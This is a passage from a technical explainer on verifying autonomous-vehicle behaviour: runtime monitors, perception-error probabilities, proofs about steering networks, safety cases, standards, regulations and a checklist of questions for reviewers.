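| Clear | r and d are None | Armed |
| Clear | any others | Clear |
| Armed | i or d is not None | Violated |
| Armed | r, i and d are None | Armed |
| Armed | i and d are None, r is Left or Right | Clear |
| Violated | any | Violated |

The monitor uses no information from inside the planner, so it works equally well whether the planner is a state machine or a neural network. However, it checks only the current run and can't prove anything about others. A rule such as "the car eventually stops" also needs a deadline, which the monitor can check with a clock. Without one, no finite run can show that the rule has been broken, because the car might still stop later.

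This monitor reports a violation after it has happened. That is soon enough for an indicator left on, because the car can still cancel it, but a "never collide" monitor of this kind would raise the alarm only at impact. The specifier should instead monitor the condition under which the fallback still works, with enough margin for the time the monitor and the fallback take to act. The fallback can otherwise start too late, as it did in some *SanDRA* simulations. When the checker relied on other vehicles' most likely paths, the vehicles sometimes departed from them, and no safe action was left by the time the fail-safe action started.

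The measured delay has to include every step from the sensor to the brake. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that connected the model checker Spin to a simulated car. The check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging messages took about three seconds, in which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 60 metres. Chandler and colleagues avoided this delay by writing a small model checker directly into their robot's code and giving it only a snapshot of nearby obstacles.

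Another way to gain time is to monitor the assumptions behind a proof. In the thesis *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, Aniculăesei (2024) points out that monitors for requirements cannot detect a false assumption about the environment if nobody has written that assumption down. Aniculăesei derives separate monitors from explicit assumptions and tests them on a hospital robot and on software that estimates a vehicle's speed. Suppose a following distance is safe only if the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If that car is measured braking at 9 m/s², the proof no longer applies, even though the cars have not collided yet. A monitor for this assumption could start the fallback while there is still some gap between them.

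### A correct rule with a wrong input

All these arrangements rely on the perception system's output. If perception misses a motorcycle and sets g to true, the lane-change machine commits as its rules require and steers into the rider. A checker that takes its list of vehicles from the same perception system will approve the manoeuvre. It can catch the error only if it has other information, such as data from a radar that the planner doesn't use. The simplex study leaves perception error out of its model and suggests safety margins, which do not help with a vehicle that perception has missed.

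One response is to put probabilities on the errors. Suppose that at each step the gap is really clear with probability c, that perception reports an occupied gap as clear with probability ε, and that it misses a clear gap with probability δ. If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance that a lane change begins into an occupied gap is

(1 − c)ε / ((1 − c)ε + c(1 − δ)).

In dense traffic c might be 0.2. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the result is 0.0044, so about one lane change in 226 is into an occupied gap, although perception wrongly reports an occupied gap as clear only once in 1,000 times. The rate is higher because the car keeps checking until perception reports a clear gap, and in dense traffic most of the gaps it checks are occupied. Requiring several clear readings in a row would help if the errors were independent, but a motorcycle hidden behind a lorry is likely to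 stay hidden for all of them.

### Failure probabilities for a warehouse vehicle

A probabilistic model checker can do such calculations for larger systems. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) modelled a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. They described its situation by four yes-or-no facts: whether it is passing through a door, near an obstacle, near a person or near another vehicle. Of the 16 possible situations, they left out the four that combine a door with an obstacle, assuming that these had not occurred in testing.

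Each of the other 12 situations became a state, with probabilities of moving to other situations or to a single failure state. For example, a vehicle in the empty situation stays there with probability 0.85, meets a person with probability 0.03 and fails with probability 0.01. The model checker then calculated the probability of failure in fewer than 10 steps.

| Nearby at the start, away from doors | Probability of failure |
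|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 0.44 |
| A person | 0.37 |
| A person and another vehicle | 0.22 |
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| An obstacle, a person and another vehicle | 0.11 |

These were the highest and lowest results in the model and three in between. Oddly, the most crowded situation is the safest. The vehicle might drive more carefully there, but the probabilities might also be unrepresentative, and Proma and colleagues call the study a preliminary assessment. The failure state combines every kind of failure, so 0.44 is not the probability of hitting someone. The figures are better evidence that the method can rank situations than of how safe any real vehicle is.

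The model also treats "person detected" as equivalent to "person present". A missed person can appear only as part of the overall failure probability, so the model can't show how much a better detector would help. To show this, it would need separate variables in each situation for what is there and what the perception system detects, as in the lane-change calculation. The four missing situations also matter, since a blocked doorway may be dangerous in use even if it is rare in tests.

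### Bounds on end-to-end steering

Some researchers try to prove properties of the network itself. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images at a constant 20 miles per hour. They trained two networks for a highway and two for an urban arterial, one of each pair only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, night and low sun.

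They varied the strength of each disturbance. At each position along the road they rendered one clear image and one disturbed image and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_disturbed − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

Bound propagation then takes a whole range of s and calculates, layer by layer through the network, a range that the steering output cannot leave. This output range may be wider than necessary, so Ghalan and colleagues divided s into 16 parts at each position to keep the output range tight.

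The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. They calculated that a constant steering error of about 0.8 degrees would use up this margin in 1.85 seconds, and set that error as the limit. A network passed if the disturbance could not shift its steering by more than the limit on average along the road, even if the disturbance's strength changed from one position to the next. They compared the results with simulated laps with the disturbance at full strength.

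| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved; stayed in lane | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear only | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane |
| Arterial, all conditions | Not proved; stayed in lane | Not proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane |

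The proof and the laps gave the same result in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the steering exceeded the limit only if the strength varied along the road in a particular way, and the laps did not include that variation. Each calculation took a few minutes and covered more combinations than anyone could drive. The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had chosen the 1.85 seconds using laps on that road. The team then used the same value on the arterial.

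For the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, the worst steering error came at intermediate strengths, 0.41 for fog and 0.60 for low sun. At full strength the errors were 69% and 37% of the limit, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both cases. The car left its lane on laps run at full strength, so the larger errors at weaker strengths can't be the direct cause, although Ghalan and colleagues use them to explain the failure. The car failed where the calculated average error was within the limit, which suggests that the average can miss errors that matter. Left and right errors cancel out in the average, and once a car drifts, its camera is no longer at the positions used in the calculation.

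The proof therefore bounds a network's average response to a family of blended images and does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. A half-strength blend may also differ from real light fog. The proof does not cover rain, snow, glare, combinations of disturbances, braking, other traffic, junctions or any decisions about manoeuvres. Production networks are also far larger.

### Explicit rules or more driving

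Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues for safeguards around the network because even the best models hallucinate and a car can't retry after a bad output. He told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a head start, and that its experience doesn't settle the debate.

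Another argument for explicit checks is that fatal crashes are rare, which makes improvements hard to demonstrate by driving. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about 6.6 billion kilometres of testing to show a rate below one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres. By mid-2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered less than a tenth of that testing distance, using several versions of the software. A record of that length can reveal a difference in injury crashes, but is unlikely to reveal a difference in deaths.

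Elluswamy argues that driving software should learn from data because human values are hard to write down. For example, deciding whether to cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle takes many small judgements, which a network can learn from people who make them every day. According to Teslarati, Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving daily, and the company tests new versions in a learned simulator. Driving on real roads also tests the whole system with real sensors and around real people, whereas a proof covers only what is in the model. Waymo considers driverless miles irreplaceable and argues that miles with a human supervisor can hide problems that appear only when the car is solely responsible.

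The argument from values is strong against writing a complete set of driving rules, but not against using a small set to check the network's decisions. A rule can require enough room to stop without codifying good judgement. In the *SanDRA* tests, such a check took a fraction of a second and prevented collisions that a language model would otherwise have caused. It also applies from the first mile after a software update, when the new version has no record on the road. But it can use only facts that the car can measure, and only driving can show how often the car measures them wrongly. Developers also have to test the checker on the road for needless braking, since a car that stops hard in moving traffic can cause a crash.

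## Using the results in a safety case

Before a driverless car goes on public roads, its maker has to persuade people outside the company that it is safe. The maker sets out the argument in a document called a safety case, and proofs about a model are only part of the evidence it needs. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which describes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. "Safe" means free of unreasonable risk, so somebody also has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

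Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim branches into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence. Assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them, and a diamond marks any claim that still lacks support.

### From a proof to a claim

In the repaired lane-change machine, i equals d in every reachable Finished state. What matters to other drivers is that the car never moves to a side it did not signal. To infer this from the proof, the company has to show several other things.

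| What must also be true | How it could fail | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The code matches the model | A programmer removes the condition r = i | A fresh model extracted from every release |
| Nothing else steers the car | An emergency system swerves left while the machine is indicating right | A list of every component that can command the steering |
| The commands take effect | i is Right, but the bulb has failed | A monitor that compares commands with measurements |
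| The tool is trustworthy | A bug in the model checker hides a violation | A second tool, and planted faults that the first one must find |
| The property is the right one | The car indicates for a tenth of a second and then moves | Review by people who did not write the property |

This proof needs no assumptions about traffic, but proofs of most other properties rely on assumptions. To claim that the car eventually changes lane, for example, the company would also have to justify its assumptions about steady requests and gaps.

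Krook separates trust in the tool from trust in the model. A company can gather evidence that the proof method is sound and that the tool implements it correctly, then reuse that evidence in later projects. A model of a behaviour planner leaves out most of the software's detail and is specific to one problem, so the company has to justify each new model separately. If software translates the code into the model, the company needs evidence for the translator too.

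### What the proof requires of the sensors and brakes

Krook and colleagues, whose paper forms part of both Krook's and Selvaraj's theses, work through a claim about pedestrians. They begin with a limit on how often the car may hit someone, which depends on the speed of the impact. Below 10 km/h the limit is one impact in 100,000 hours of driving, and above 40 km/h it is one in a billion. They assume that on urban roads at 50 km/h a pedestrian appears in the car's way once in 1,000 hours. For the slowest impacts, the car may therefore fail in at most

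1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01

of these encounters.

The formal guarantee leaves out the probability and requires that no impact ever occurs, □¬collision. To prove it, an engineer needs a model of each part of the car and of its surroundings. Krook and colleagues give simple examples of these models. In them, x, v and a are the car's position, speed and acceleration, x_p and v_p are the pedestrian's position and sideways speed, and x̂_p is the sensors' reading of x_p.

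| Part | Formal requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | ¬safe → a_req = a_min | When the situation stops being safe, request the hardest braking |
| Sensing | (x_p ≤ range → x̂_p − x_p ≤ ε) ∧ (x_p ≥ x → x̂_p ≥ x) | Never report a pedestrian in range as more than ε too far ahead, or one in front as behind |
| Actuation | a_min ≤ a_req ≤ a_max → a ≤ a_req + δ | Deliver the requested braking to within δ |
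| Operational design domain | v ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ v_p ≤ 10 | The car does not reverse, and pedestrians stay below a maximum speed |

If a proof shows that these models together rule out every impact, an impact can happen only when some part of the car or its surroundings departs from its model. The models then become the requirements for the teams that build the parts. Each team receives a share of the 0.01, for example 0.007 for sensing, 0.001 for planning and 0.002 for actuation. The shares can be added even if the failures are related, because the probability that at least one part fails can't exceed their sum.

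The main practical benefit is in testing. The sensing team can check its requirement against recorded drives, since the requirement doesn't depend on what the car did next, and the recordings stay useful when the planner changes. The planning team can check much of its work by comparing outputs with inputs. Braking still needs tests in a moving vehicle, but these no longer depend on the other parts.

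The shares are stricter than they look, because the proof applies only if every part behaves as modelled throughout an encounter. Suppose an encounter lasts for 50 sensor readings and errors are independent. A sensor that meets its requirement in 99.9% of readings would violate it at least once in about 5% of encounters, which is seven times its share. A safety case therefore needs the failure rate per encounter, not only the accuracy per reading.

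For impacts above 40 km/h, the same calculation allows a much lower failure rate, one in a million encounters. A proof of "no impacts" doesn't show how severe an impact would be once an assumption fails, so if the company relied on that proof alone, the parts would have to meet this lower rate. The company could instead prove a weaker guarantee, such as "no impact above 40 km/h", using looser limits on the errors. The parts would presumably exceed those limits less often.

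Krook and colleagues also give no evidence for their assumption about pedestrians' speed and assign it no share of the 0.01. If a runner exceeded the assumed limit in one encounter in 200, that alone could take up half of the 0.01. They present the method as one possible argument and call for case studies of complex systems to test it.

### Proofs that pass for the wrong reason

Selvaraj describes two modelling errors that can make a faulty controller appear safe. In the first, the environment adapts to the car. An engineer has to exclude obstacles that appear too close for any car to avoid. If they do so by requiring every obstacle to leave the car enough room to stop, obstacles in the model may move out of the way of a car that never brakes. In the second, the assumptions exclude every situation in which the car would have to act, so any controller passes. Selvaraj proves conditions that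 rule out both errors. A reviewer can also do a rough check by replacing the model's planner with one that never brakes. If the proof still succeeds, it is not evidence that the real planner is safe.

A correct proof can also establish less than the safety case claims. Selvaraj proved that a controller never lets the car exceed a certain speed at or beyond a certain position. The thesis assumes that this prevents a collision with the object ahead. The assumption is reasonable if another component chooses the position and speed properly, but the safety case then needs a separate branch for that component.

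### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main standard for managing the risk from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how likely someone is to avert the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. According to Selvaraj, the standard recommends semi-formal and formal methods for components at the higher levels and makes no recommendation for or against them at the lower ones. A semi-formal notation has fixed symbols but leaves some of their meaning open. For example, the same statechart can behave differently in different tools.

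ISO 26262 fits driverless cars imperfectly. Its third rating, controllability, usually lowers the required safety level because a driver can brake. Without a driver, more of the software falls into the strict levels. Krook and colleagues add that the standard covers formal methods only for software design, where a component turns inputs into outputs, and has no guidance on applying them to a planner that interacts with traffic.

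ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see a motorcycle behind a lorry. Engineers set a target rate for such triggering events and redesign the system if they can't meet it. They must also show that the risk from situations nobody has identified is low enough. A proof can't show this, because its model contains only situations that somebody has identified.

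UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around the safety case. Selvaraj reports that the standard highly recommends formal methods for verification and validation but does not prescribe a development process.

Aviation certification authorities use DO-178C for airborne software. Its objectives are more demanding when a failure would have more serious consequences. A supplement, DO-333, lets a company meet some of the verification objectives through formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. The company must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify why its method is sound, and state and justify every assumption. These conditions would be a sensible minimum for a car's safety case too.

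### What regulators require

The UN forum adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are a Global Technical Regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation as requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, to validate by simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and to monitor and report after release, but does not list formal specification as a requirement.

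Manufacturers can largely choose what evidence to present. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group responsible for the rules, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. A formal proof can therefore support a safety case, but its weight depends on whether the assessor understands it.

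The rules' comparison with a competent human driver would be hard to formalise anyway. Sogokon and colleagues observe that requirements which refer to a person of a certain skill can be difficult or impossible to express in logic. They describe a project in which Webster and colleagues formalised three short passages of the *Rules of the Air*, a document of about 15,000 words, and used model checking to show that an unmanned aircraft's control system followed them. A car maker could similarly prove that its planner obeys particular rules, then use the proofs to support part of the claim of competence and driving data to support the rest.

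The EU's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems requires a documented safety concept, an audited safety management system and tests, but not a formal specification. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but doesn't prescribe a notation. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which do not require a formal specification of driving behaviour. The United States belongs to the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation but not to the one behind the UN Regulation. A member that votes for a Global Technical Regulation must start its own process to adopt it, but that process can end without a national rule.

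### What practitioners report

The law lets companies decide whether to use formal methods, so it matters why so few do. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 experts and received 130 replies. About two-thirds considered the methods ready for extensive industrial use only to a limited extent, and 27% considered them fully ready. Each expert could also choose up to 12 obstacles to their use from a list of 18.

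| Obstacle to wider use in industry | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods are poorly integrated into the design process | 66.9% |
| The methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| The methods are poorly integrated into certification | 46.9% |
| The methods cost too much for no visible immediate benefit | 26.9% |
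| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

The organisers invited leading figures in the field, including the chairs and invited speakers of a formal-methods conference. These experts know the tools well but have a stake in them, and they may be more willing to blame engineers' training than the methods. Engineers who had tried formal methods and given up might have ranked cost much higher.

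In *Formal methods in dependable systems engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed a broader group of 216 practitioners and researchers, mainly in Europe and North America. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past, but found them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main difficulties. Because the questionnaire was online, people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. People also often don't act on an intention to use a method. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found their results strongly consistent with a survey published in 1993, which suggests that the obstacles had remained despite such intentions.

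They also say that evidence that formal methods are effective and easy to use is scarce and largely anecdotal, and cite a 2015 review by Graydon that found little evidence that formal methods are effective in safety arguments. A later interview-based study, *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), again identifies expertise, usability and performance as key obstacles. Language models that draft proofs may since have reduced the need for some of that expertise, but not the expertise needed to judge the properties.

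### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can find many of the weaknesses in a submitted specification without repeating the proofs. The signs below are reasons to investigate further, but none of them proves that the system is unsafe.

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Who decided which situations to cover? | The hazard list contains only variables that are already in the state machine |
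| What happens when an input is missing, late or unknown? | The machine "stays in its current state", with no reason for each case |
| How does the car reach a minimal risk condition from each state? | One manoeuvre called "safe stop" serves for all of them |
| Which tool and version determine what the diagram means? | The answer is "standard UML" |
| What run would violate each property? | Nobody can produce one |
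| Does a proof fail when someone plants a fault? | Every check passed the first time, and nobody tried |
| Did the tool search all reachable states? | The report states "verified" but omits the number of steps or the confidence level |
| What traffic does the environment model exclude? | The answer is "worst-case traffic", without speeds or braking rates |
| Who chose the numbers, and from what data? | The limits happen to match what the current car can do |
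| Which software release does the proof cover? | The proof is older than the code in the car |
| How often do sensing and braking break their assumptions? | The figures are per reading or per kilometre, while the argument needs them per encounter |
| Why should anyone trust the tool? | The only reason is that other companies use it |
| What would make the company reopen the argument? | No incident, monitor alarm or change of operating area triggers a review |
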